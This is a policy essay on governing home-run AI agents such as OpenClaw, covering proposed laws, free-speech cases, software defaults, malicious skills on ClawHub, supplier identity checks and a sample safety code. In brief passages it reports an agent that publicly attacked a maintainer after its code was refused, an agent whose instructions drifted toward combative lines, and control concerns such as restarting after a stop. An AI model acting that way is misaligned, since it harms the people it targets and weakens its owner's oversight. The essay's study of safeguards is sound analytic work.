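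The bill would do more for an agent's user than for other people. An agent would have to keep records for its user, follow their wishes and avoid causing them foreseeable harm, so a hobbyist running their own agent would mostly owe these duties to themselves. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) welcomes the aim of giving people agents that work for them, but doubts that anyone can yet produce reliable records of why an agent acted. Goodman also worries about putting the FTC in charge of the register now that the president can fire its commissioners.

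The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the standards agency NIST to write guidelines that help organisations find and control agents on their own networks. It wouldn't require a hobbyist to apply for anything, although its sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, said that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).

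Another bill, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, would make AI-powered web crawlers, programs that collect pages from websites, disclose their identity and purpose (MediaPost, *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots*, 2026). It might cover an agent run from home if that agent counts as a crawler. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would not require registration but would make agents' operators and developers liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

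The EU will require providers to register most high-risk AI systems in a database once the delayed duties take effect. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) estimates that most agents fall outside the categories that must be registered, and notes that registration does not control how a system behaves. China has required some companies to file their algorithms with the government since 2022, and extended this to certain public generative AI services in 2023. Neither the EU's rules nor China's cover an agent that a person runs only for themselves. But Chinese websites must verify the identity of people who post, so the police may be able to trace an agent's operator through its accounts.

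### Is running an agent a form of speech?

An American licensing law would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people ask permission before they publish, and programmers have argued since the 1990s that this protection covers code.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. The government treated encryption as a weapon at the time and told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that source code, the form in which people write and read programs, can be expression. They struck down the licensing rules because officials had too much discretion and applicants had no prompt way to challenge a refusal in court. They stressed that not all software is expressive. The full court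 withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide, so *Bernstein* is not a binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But code also makes computers do things, and the court said the government may regulate that function if it has a substantial reason and restricts no more speech than necessary. The encryption export rules he challenged had changed by then, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were lawful.

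The courts have been more cautious about files for 3D-printed guns. In 2013 the State Department told a Texas company, Defense Distributed, to take its files offline, and the company sued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let it publish while the case continued, finding that the risk to national security outweighed a temporary loss of speech. The court did not decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states then sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the settlement because officials had not followed the proper procedure. In a separate case over a New Jersey law against distributing such files, the Third Circuit ruled against the company in 2026 and held that the First Amendment does not automatically cover all code.

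These cases mostly concern publishing code. Posting OpenClaw's source code shows other programmers how it works. When someone runs it, it sends emails and changes files, even if nobody reads the code. Under the reasoning in *Junger*, the government has more freedom to regulate running software than publishing it. A law that left Automaton's code free to download but required a permit to give the agent money would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than one that required a licence to publish the code.

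But agents also produce speech when they run. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's rule that people needed a permit to promote a cause door to door, partly because it prevented them from speaking anonymously. Someone who uses an agent to publish political opinions could make the same argument against a licence. The government couldn't simply cite amateur radio licences as a precedent, because the Court has accepted radio licensing on the ground that frequencies are scarce, and in 1997 it refused to apply that reasoning to the internet. Requiring a permit only for payments or rented servers would avoid most of these objections, but it wouldn't have covered MJ Rathbun's blog.

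## Could agent builders govern themselves?

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private groups, so a club can set conditions for its members that Congress might be unable to impose on everyone. American rocket clubs made their hobby safer this way. Agent builders have no comparable club, but they have the foundation behind OpenClaw, OpenClaw's skill marketplace ClawHub, and volunteer software projects that decide whether to accept an agent's work.

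### Who decides for OpenClaw?

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the program would "live in a foundation" that OpenAI would continue to support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*).

By that August the foundation was a registered American non-profit. OpenClaw's announcement lists ten full-time staff and names the University of Michigan as the largest donor and OpenAI as a major one. The foundation promises to keep the program under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. It has also set up councils on subjects such as agent identity and testing, and these councils could eventually write standards.

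Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", and he leads a team inside OpenAI that works on improvements to OpenClaw. OpenAI also helps pay for the foundation, although the foundation wants to be "the Switzerland of AI". The announcement names no board or committee that could overrule him, whereas American rocketry's codes go through a committee that includes insurers and enforcement officials. One advantage of his control is that he could make the program safer for every new user with a single release. But the foundation's slogan is "Your agent, your machine, your rules", which suggests little interest in telling owners what to do.

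### What the software allows by default

OpenClaw's *Security* says the program has "conservative defaults". That is mostly a fair description of the settings that control who can reach the agent. On an ordinary computer, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine. Most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent.

The defaults are much looser about what the agent can do. In early April 2026, OpenClaw (2026) made "YOLO mode" (you only live once) the default. In this mode, an agent outside a sandbox can run commands on its owner's machine without asking. The release notes give no reason for the change. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls the lack of prompts "intentional UX" (a deliberate user-experience choice) and says it isn't a vulnerability by itself. A sandbox would contain the damage from a bad command, but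 according to the project's introductory file, the main session doesn't use one unless the owner sets it up.

Owners can choose settings stricter than the default. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a "cautious" preset, under which the agent runs commands from an approved list, asks about any others, and refuses to run those if it can't get an answer. In an earlier version of the page, OpenClaw advised users to "prefer allowlists when possible", but its default doesn't follow that advice.

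Later releases loosened some defaults and tightened others. One let agents on a shared installation read each other's conversations, including those of other users, unless the owner restricts this (OpenClaw's *Release notes*). OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) added a message history that omits the text of the messages, and a page where owners can revoke standing permissions. It also let owners choose an access level for each session, from read-only to full, but existing sessions kept their old settings.

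Even careful owners may struggle to do all this. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar programs and found that several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities. They concluded that running these agents securely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration. A hobbyist who installed OpenClaw because it needs no programming is unlikely to have that knowledge or to configure the program carefully enough.

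### How ClawHub screens skills

ClawHub barely checked skills before thieves uploaded hundreds of malicious ones in early 2026. That February, OpenClaw began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. VirusTotal compared the files with known malware, and an AI model analyzed the instructions and scripts to determine what they would do. ClawHub automatically approved skills the model classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It repeated the scan daily in case a harmless skill became dangerous.

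OpenClaw admitted that this was "not a silver bullet", because an instruction in plain English to steal a password contains no virus. Malware scanners also don't address carelessness. TechInformed reports that the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills and found that 283 (7%) had critical flaws that exposed passwords or similar secrets.

The program itself then became stricter about installation. From the end of March, OpenClaw (2026) blocked a skill by default if the built-in check found dangerous code or the scan failed. At about the same time, it became less careful about what an agent runs. Judging by their version numbers, the stricter release and the one that introduced YOLO mode were two days apart.

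ClawHub now uses two outside scanners, SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G, and passes their findings to its own reviewer, ClawScan. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the main question is whether the access a skill requests fits its stated purpose. For example, a skill that posts to social media needs the account's password, but a weather skill doesn't. Each skill gets a verdict, such as "pass" or "malicious", and a separate rating of how much power it has. ClawHub also rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, because A.I.G can't yet inspect them.

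Publishers can lose their accounts too. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes daily checks for signs of abuse. A publisher who crosses a threshold can get an automatic warning, and ClawHub may act against the account if the problem remains after a deadline. Banned publishers can appeal, but if ClawHub still doesn't verify identities, they can also come back under another name.

Even the best scanner in Xiong and Zhang's comparison missed many skills it should have flagged. Rotifer, which promotes its own scanner, reports that ClawHub removed its most popular skill only after 311,000 downloads. Some of those downloads may have been fake.

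### Software projects that turn agents away

Some of the clearest rules come from people who receive agents' work. When the agent MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, the project already required a human who understood the change. This was mainly because reviewers were scarce, and volunteers have to read every change that an agent can produce without stopping. "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code," the matplotlib developer Tim Hoffmann wrote in a comment that Fuqua quotes.

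Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now makes contributors responsible for whatever they submit, whether or not they used AI. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, a library for numerical computing, is more specific. An agent may not submit code on its own, and "a human must check any generated code". SciPy's *AI Policy* uses almost the same words.

Other projects have added their own conditions:

- silx's *Policy on generative AI* adopts NumPy's policy and forbids AI on issues marked easy, because their value is that a person learns by solving them. MJ Rathbun had picked exactly this kind of task.
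- napari's *AI use policy and guidelines* tells contributors to read every change themselves and be able to explain why it is an improvement.
- NatCap's *AI Policy* covers a registry of add-ons. Developers must review an add-on for bugs before submitting it and disclose any use of AI.
- elementary's *Generative AI Policy* bans AI-generated contributions altogether, including artwork and documentation.

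Projects are arriving at similar rules, mostly by copying each other. In a reply to stefanv's *Community Considerations Around AI Contributions*, a napari team member complained that every project was struggling with the same questions on its own and saw value in a shared policy.

There is little evidence yet of how many unwanted submissions these rules have prevented. Their most obvious benefit is that they let reviewers refuse quickly. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* gives maintainers a standard reply to paste and an "Extractive" label for submissions that take more effort than they are worth. If a project received 20 agent submissions a week, and a full review took 30 minutes but a standard refusal took two, refusing them all this way would cut the weekly work from ten hours to 40 minutes.

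But the reviewer has to recognise the agent. MJ Rathbun's account was easy to identify as an agent's, whereas someone who submits an agent's code under their own name may claim to have read it. Matplotlib's refusal kept the agent's code out of the library but also provoked the attack on Scott Shambaugh.

### A code of practice for home-run agents

Each of these rules protects only one marketplace or project. A code for people who run agents would have to protect everyone else as well. It would also need rules that anyone can check, which the model rocket code has and the 2011 biology codes lack.

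Here is an example for an individual whose agent can contact strangers or spend money. The numbers are first guesses that a community could adjust as it learned from accidents.

| Rule | What the software could do by default |
|---|---|
| **1. Test in isolation.** Run a new agent in a sandbox for two weeks and at least 100 tasks, with test accounts and no access to strangers or money. Repeat for 20 tasks after changing the model or adding a tool that can send, pay or delete. | Start in a sandbox and count the tasks |
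| **2. Name a contact.** Label the agent's public accounts as an AI agent's and give an address that a person reads every day. | Ask for an address during setup and add it to emails and profiles |
| **3. Limit spending.** Give the agent a prepaid balance of at most $50 a month, which it can't top up. | Limit spending on models; a card company has to enforce the rest |
| **4. Keep a separate log.** Copy every message, command and file change to a place the agent can't alter, and keep it for 90 days. | Send the copies, once the owner has provided somewhere to put them |
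| **5. Check changes to instructions.** Let the agent propose changes, but read them before they take effect and keep the old versions. Repeat the same ten test tasks every week. | Lock the instruction files, show each proposed change and run the tests |
| **6. Test the stop.** Before the first live run, and every month afterwards, stop the agent from another device and check that it stays stopped for an hour. | Remind the owner, and pause the agent if they miss a test |
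| **7. Read posts about people.** Don't let the agent publish anything about a named private person until you have read it. | Hold public posts for approval |

The test period has a minimum number of tasks because even a long test provides little evidence about an agent that is mostly idle. The customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation behaved well until round 60, so a test that ended before then would have missed the problem. No test period can catch every later change. The weekly tests are meant to detect drift caused by the agent's notes, which change too often for anyone to approve each edit.

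OpenClaw already has parts of this code. Owners can halt a run by typing a phrase such as "stop openclaw", and a test version from February 2026 added equivalents in other languages (OpenClaw (2026)). The monthly test lasts an hour because the default heartbeat timer wakes an agent every thirty minutes, and an agent that has stopped one task might start again the next time it wakes.

The log is harder to protect. OpenClaw's trust model treats anyone who can change the program's own files as a trusted operator. An agent that can run any command on the same machine can probably change those files, so a log kept on that machine would be poor evidence. The lock on the instruction files has the same weakness unless the agent runs in a sandbox. Rule 1 puts the agent in a sandbox only for the test period, so the default would have to keep it there afterwards.

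The code calls for approval only before public posts and changes to instructions. An owner who had to approve every command would soon start clicking "yes" without reading.

MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to read and approve the article about Shambaugh before it went online. Shambaugh would have had an address to write to, and the old versions of SOUL.md would have shown when the combative lines appeared. But the operator, who didn't want the agent to consult them, might well have switched off the approval step.

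### What could a community withhold?

An agent community has less to offer its members than a rocket club, and therefore less to withdraw.

ClawHub could list skills only from publishers who follow a code of conduct, much as NatCap's registry sets conditions for add-ons. This would affect publishers, but people who only run an agent could still download skills or have the agent write its own. Software projects could refuse to review code from an agent with no named contact, though this would not affect an operator whose agent only sends emails.

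Shared sites such as GitHub and the large social networks have more influence. If they required a contact for every agent account, an operator who refused would lose access to most of the people the agent was meant to reach. The sites would have to agree to this, and an agent that pretends to be a person could still get an account.

As a reward for joining, the foundation could arrange group insurance for owners who keep a separate log and test the stop, as rocket clubs do for members who obey the safety code. Such a policy would be hard to price, and it would appeal most to people who use agents for paid work and have income or assets to protect.

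### Would people copy the software and leave?

The strongest objection to self-regulation is that nobody needs the community's permission. A rocket flyer can't copy a factory-made motor, but the MIT licence allows anyone to copy OpenClaw, delete the safety features and publish the result. Rivals such as Hermes Agent already have large followings, so a stricter OpenClaw could lose users to a looser program. Most owners could also keep using OpenClaw and just change a setting.

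Defenders of self-regulation can reply that most people keep the settings they are given. Evidence from other software supports this. In 2018 a Google engineer said fewer than one in ten active accounts used two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Google later turned it on automatically for more than 150 million people and reported in 2022 that break-ins to those accounts had fallen by half. Unsafe default settings also stay in place. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying about 60 common factory logins, though some devices gave their owners no easy way to change the login.

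These examples are imperfect guides to agents. Two-step verification interrupts people occasionally, while an agent that asks before each command could stop work dozens of times a night, which would give owners a good reason to turn the prompts off. A spending limit they never reach or a log they never see is more likely to last, because they would have less reason to remove it. Nobody seems to have counted how many OpenClaw owners have changed the command setting. If most have kept the default, most OpenClaw agents outside a sandbox now run commands without asking.

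Copies can also be stricter than the original. Kilo's *Exec Approvals* describes a hosted version of OpenClaw that blocks all commands on the host machine until the owner approves a list. NVIDIA's *Which Runtime Surfaces Blocked AI Agent Network Requests to an Operator* (2026) describes the company's wrapper, NemoClaw, which blocks unapproved network connections and lets the operator allow them for one session. A beginner who starts with either gets more protection without having to understand the settings.

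How much a safer default would achieve depends on who switches it off. Suppose it prevents a fraction *e* of the accidents among owners who keep it, and that these owners would otherwise cause a share *s* of all accidents. Total accidents then fall by

$$s \times e$$

If 80% of owners keep a default that halves their accidents, and all owners are equally accident-prone, total accidents fall by 40%. But the owners who remove the default may be the most reckless. If that 20% cause half of all accidents, the total falls by only 25%.

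## What can the companies that supply models do?

An OpenClaw owner can switch off any safety setting in the program, but not a check that runs on a supplier's computers. Most home-built agents rely on companies that rent out models, and OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some customers for identity documents. In April 2026, Anthropic made many home-run agents far more expensive over a single weekend, which was an unplanned test of a supplier's power over the hobby.

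### What a builder needs from others

An agent needs a model and a computer to run on. To affect anyone else it also needs accounts, and sometimes money.

| What the agent needs | Who supplies it | What the supplier can do | Who is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Check the customer, monitor and refuse requests, raise the price, close the account | Owners who run an open-weight model themselves |
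| Computing power | Cloud companies | Check the customer, shut down the server | Owners who use their own machine |
| Accounts | Email services, GitHub, social networks | Ask for a contact, limit posts, close the account | Agents that work only on their owner's files |
| Money | Banks, card companies, payment services | Cap spending, block a payment, close the account | Agents that spend nothing or, like Automaton, use cryptocurrency |

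The model's supplier is in the best position to notice trouble, because it receives the agent's instructions and results at every step. A cloud company usually knows only that a server is busy, and a bank knows only that someone paid a web host $12.

### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that organisations would need to show a government-issued ID to use some of its future models, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*. The rule applied to the API, which programs such as OpenClaw use to reach a model. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* sets out the current version of the rule.

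OpenAI also vets people who want help with cybersecurity. Its models refuse many requests about hacking because the same answer can help a defender or an attacker. Members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, get fewer refusals. Anthropic describes its own checks in *Identity verification on Claude*.

| | OpenAI's developer verification | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, for individuals | Anthropic's identity check |
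|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Asking to use certain products, features or models | Applying for fewer refusals on defensive security work | Using certain capabilities, "routine platform integrity checks", or other safety and legal reasons |
| What the company collects | A physical government photo ID and sometimes a selfie; for a business, its official records | Proof of identity and details of the intended work | A physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie |
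| What it unlocks | The product or model in question | Help with tasks such as analysing malware and testing patches, on some models | The capability in question, or continued use of the account |
| What happens if it fails | The customer keeps their existing access | The customer keeps ordinary access | The customer can try again, then ask Anthropic to look into it |

A hobbyist can't get everything a company can, even with perfect documents. Individuals can apply only for Daybreak's Blue tier. The Red tier, which allows more advanced security testing, is for organisations, and only Red members get fewer refusals from the newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026), Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program also takes applications from organisations. Members of that program must let Anthropic keep their data so it can watch for misuse.

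Individual Daybreak members also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI gave existing members until October 1, 2026 to register one. The key makes it harder for a thief to take over a vetted account, but it doesn't stop members from misusing their own accounts. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

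An Anthropic spokesperson said in June 2026 that the company's identity checks were for a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and would give those users a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic's own page lists broader triggers for a check, and the company doesn't publish how many people it checks.

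These checks might not have applied to MJ Rathbun's operator, because the agent wrote code and blog posts, which ordinary models do for almost anyone. A verified identity would have been most useful afterwards, when Shambaugh could have asked a court to order the supplier to reveal it. The supplier may not need to see a passport for that, since payment records often lead to a name.

### The end of the flat rate

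Until April 2026, many people ran OpenClaw on a Claude subscription, which cost $20 to $200 a month. Anthropic had designed these plans for people who type a question and read the answer, but an agent can run all night and sends the model a long text each time it activates.

In January Anthropic blocked outside programs that posed as its own coding tool, Claude Code. According to VentureBeat, an Anthropic engineer said the tools caused bugs the company couldn't diagnose. The new safeguards also banned some accounts by mistake, and Anthropic had to restore them. In February Google restricted the accounts of some subscribers who had connected OpenClaw to its coding tool Antigravity, saying this was degrading the service for others.

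The larger change came on April 3, when Anthropic announced that subscriptions would stop covering OpenClaw the next day and other outside tools later. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*. Owners could still use Claude, but they had to pay for what their agents used.

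The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that some users expected to pay 10 to 50 times as much as before. Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance. At the API price, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million *tokens* (pieces of words) that it read and $15 per million that it wrote. OpenClaw's heartbeat wakes an agent 48 times a day. If the agent reads 20,000 tokens each time and writes 500, a day of heartbeats costs

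$$48 \times \left(20{,}000 \times \frac{\$3}{10^6} + 500 \times \frac{\$15}{10^6}\right) \approx \$3.24$$

or about $97 a month, before the agent has done any work for its owner. Discounts for repeated text would reduce this, but it is still a large increase for someone on a $20 plan.

The Next Web also reports that an agent running for a full day can use $1,000 to $5,000 of Claude at API prices. That can't be typical, because the same article estimates that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running, which at $1,000 each would come to $135 million a day. But a few very heavy users would have been enough to make a flat price unprofitable.

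OpenAI took the opposite course. In January the maker of OpenCode, another outside tool, said it was working with OpenAI to let subscribers to OpenAI's coding tool use their plans in OpenCode. In February OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger. Axios reports that after the April change, some owners looked into models they could run on their own machines. Nobody has published a count of how many paid more, moved to OpenAI or gave up. OpenClaw's stars on GitHub rose by almost half between early March and May, so there is no sign that the hobby shrank.

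The episode shows how quickly a supplier can act. Anthropic changed the terms for all of its subscribers in a day, without having to find their agents or know which subscribers were hobbyists. The radio inspectors of 1912 had nothing like this power. But one supplier can achieve little alone, because customers who disliked Anthropic's new price could switch to another supplier.

The price rise was poorly targeted as a safety measure. An article that defames a stranger costs a few cents to write, while a harmless agent that organizes files all night may cost a great deal to run. Metering does give owners a reason not to leave an agent running unwatched for days, but The Next Web expected it to hurt hobbyists and people who work alone the most.

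Anthropic didn't present the change as a safety measure, and critics suspected that it wanted to weaken a competitor. It kept its own Claude Code in the subscriptions. Steinberger accused it of copying OpenClaw's popular features before moving to "lock out open source". Cost alone is a believable explanation, since a flat fee loses money on a customer whose machine runs around the clock. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stay open, because it could win the customers Anthropic was turning away.

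### Operators who use several suppliers

MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from different companies, so each company received only part of the record. Suppliers could share information about suspicious accounts, as banks do about fraud. That would make such an operator easier to spot, but some of the information would be about customers who have done nothing wrong, and one supplier's mistaken ban could shut a person out of all the others.

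A more serious case followed between late September and early October 2026, when someone used AI to break into several South Korean financial institutions, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The attacker used a hacking agent developed in China and language models from several suppliers. Avis reports that the attacker's tools included Claude Code and that the attacker stole data on roughly 68,000 people.

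CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated the campaign, describes it in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). It thinks the attacker may be a 26-year-old in the Chinese province of Guangdong, but can't confirm this (Stanciuc, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, 2026). The clues came from personal details that CrowdStrike found while analysing the attacker's servers and sessions with AI coding tools (The Straits Times, *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China*, 2026), rather than from an identity check. Avis adds that the attacker had left these files open on the internet.

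Avis goes too far in concluding that an identity register would have done no better. This attacker was unusually careless, and a verified name might have been the only lead to a careful one. A check might also have denied the attacker Claude Code before the campaign began, although Anthropic's ban on use in China had already failed to prevent access if CrowdStrike's guess about Guangdong is right. One company's check could at most have removed one tool, because the attacker would still have had the Chinese agent and the other models.

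### Resale

Checking account holders is much less useful if they sell access to other people. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its about 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to Claude and other American models (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). The companies that make these models don't allow their use in China. Resellers advertise openly and take payment through WeChat or Alipay, according to *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026).

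The security company Team Cymru has found more than 80,000 servers that pass on requests in this way, as Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*. In one group of 304 servers, the company counted over 4,000 customer addresses in China and Hong Kong, or about 13 per server. An address isn't necessarily one person, but the figure gives an idea of how many customers can share one connection. If the supplier asks for a passport, it learns the reseller's name but nothing about the reseller's customers.

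Many of the people who buy access from resellers are probably ordinary programmers in countries the suppliers don't serve. Resale still weakens every other control, because a supplier that bans a dangerous customer can't tell whether the same person has come back through a reseller. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which limits how many accounts a reseller can open with one identity document. It also forbids members to resell Daybreak access, but it can enforce that rule only if it notices the resale.

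### How far behind are open-weight models?

Supplier checks don't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, so it matters how good those models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability with the date a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

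The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's files on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Other open-weight models that Raschka lists were further behind at release, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Amazon Ergo. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Both measures cover only released models, and companies may have had stronger unreleased ones.

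A supplier that requires an identity check for a new level of ability can therefore expect a downloadable model to match it within a few months. Downloadable models already match the ones involved in past harms. The models that MJ Rathbun used were on sale by February 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro performs as well as the best public models of September.

However, few hobbyists could run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home. Its predecessor, on which Moonshot based it, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Even when compressed to half a byte each, they would take up

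$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5\ \text{bytes} = 1.4\ \text{terabytes}$$

of memory. A top home graphics card has about 32 gigabytes, so the model would need 44 of them. Smaller models fit on a home computer but are less capable. Most people who want the best open-weight model will have to rent it, from Moonshot or another company that hosts it. Moonshot charges half as much as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

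A host could check its customers as OpenAI does. But any company with enough hardware can offer an open-weight model, so customers who object to one host's rules can choose another. The developer has more influence before it releases the files. According to Maier, Moonshot reports that it deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks on software. This restriction applied to every user and required no identity documents. But Moonshot can't update it once people have their own copies, and someone with enough skill and hardware could retrain the model.

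### Who gets turned away?

Identity checks create a collection of documents that is valuable to thieves. An outside company, Persona, holds the ID images and selfies of Claude users, and Anthropic can view them when needed, such as during an appeal. Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm identity, but it also lets Persona use the data to improve its fraud prevention. Such collections do leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users through an outside company that handled customer support.

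Some developers object to the checks themselves. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, criticizes having to give facial images and personal details to an unknown reviewer. Leaked facial images are a particular problem because people can't change their faces as they would a password.

Suppliers also ban the wrong people. Suppose that one in every thousand accounts is dangerous, and that an automatic system flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the rest. The share of flagged accounts that are dangerous is then

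$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 8\%$$

so the system would flag about eleven innocent customers for each dangerous one. The rates are invented, but any search for rare offenders has this problem, which is why a ban needs a proper appeal.

The companies' records on this are mixed. Anthropic lets banned users appeal to its safety team. OpenAI's staff can't override a failed check or explain it. In one case, OpenAI removed some individuals' Daybreak access because of an error in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of success.

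In October 2026 several Russian passport holders living outside Russia said that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes one as a paying customer in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Nobody has confirmed that nationality was the reason, and Anthropic's published rules don't mention citizenship. The customers can't work out the reason by comparing their cases, because they don't know what the company's system flagged.

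Other people can't take the test at all. Both companies reject digital IDs and temporary papers, and OpenAI makes no exceptions when it asks for identification, according to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that the keys cost money, are hard to get in some countries and can be difficult to use for people with limited vision or dexterity.

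Both companies also set age limits. Anthropic bans users under 18, and OpenAI won't admit them to Daybreak. American amateur radio has no minimum age, and the rocket clubs let 14-year-olds fly high-power motors under supervision. The companies' limits exclude teenagers, who built many of the early radio stations and rockets. An adult could supervise a teenager's agent, but neither company's identity check allows for this.

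### Hosts and payment companies

Cloud companies could check who rents a server and require a contact who answers complaints. These measures would matter most for large open-weight models and for agents like Automaton, which is meant to rent its own servers. They would not affect an agent running on someone's home computer.

The resale trade shows why it is hard to rely on hosting companies. Team Cymru's first count found 10,867 of the resellers' servers on 457 networks, and no hosting company could have removed more than about 11% of them. A rule that covered all hosts in one country would be more effective, but the servers can be in any country.

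Payment companies are fewer, so each has more influence. A card company that stopped serving a reseller or a careless host could put it out of business. But American card companies can't block payments made through WeChat or Alipay. A payment company's decision can also be as arbitrary as a model supplier's. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American diplomatic messages, although no court had convicted it of a crime.

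Payment companies can take the more modest step of enforcing the spending limit in the sample code of practice without judging anybody. A bank can issue a capped card without collecting a new document, reading the agent's messages or even knowing that the customer has an agent.
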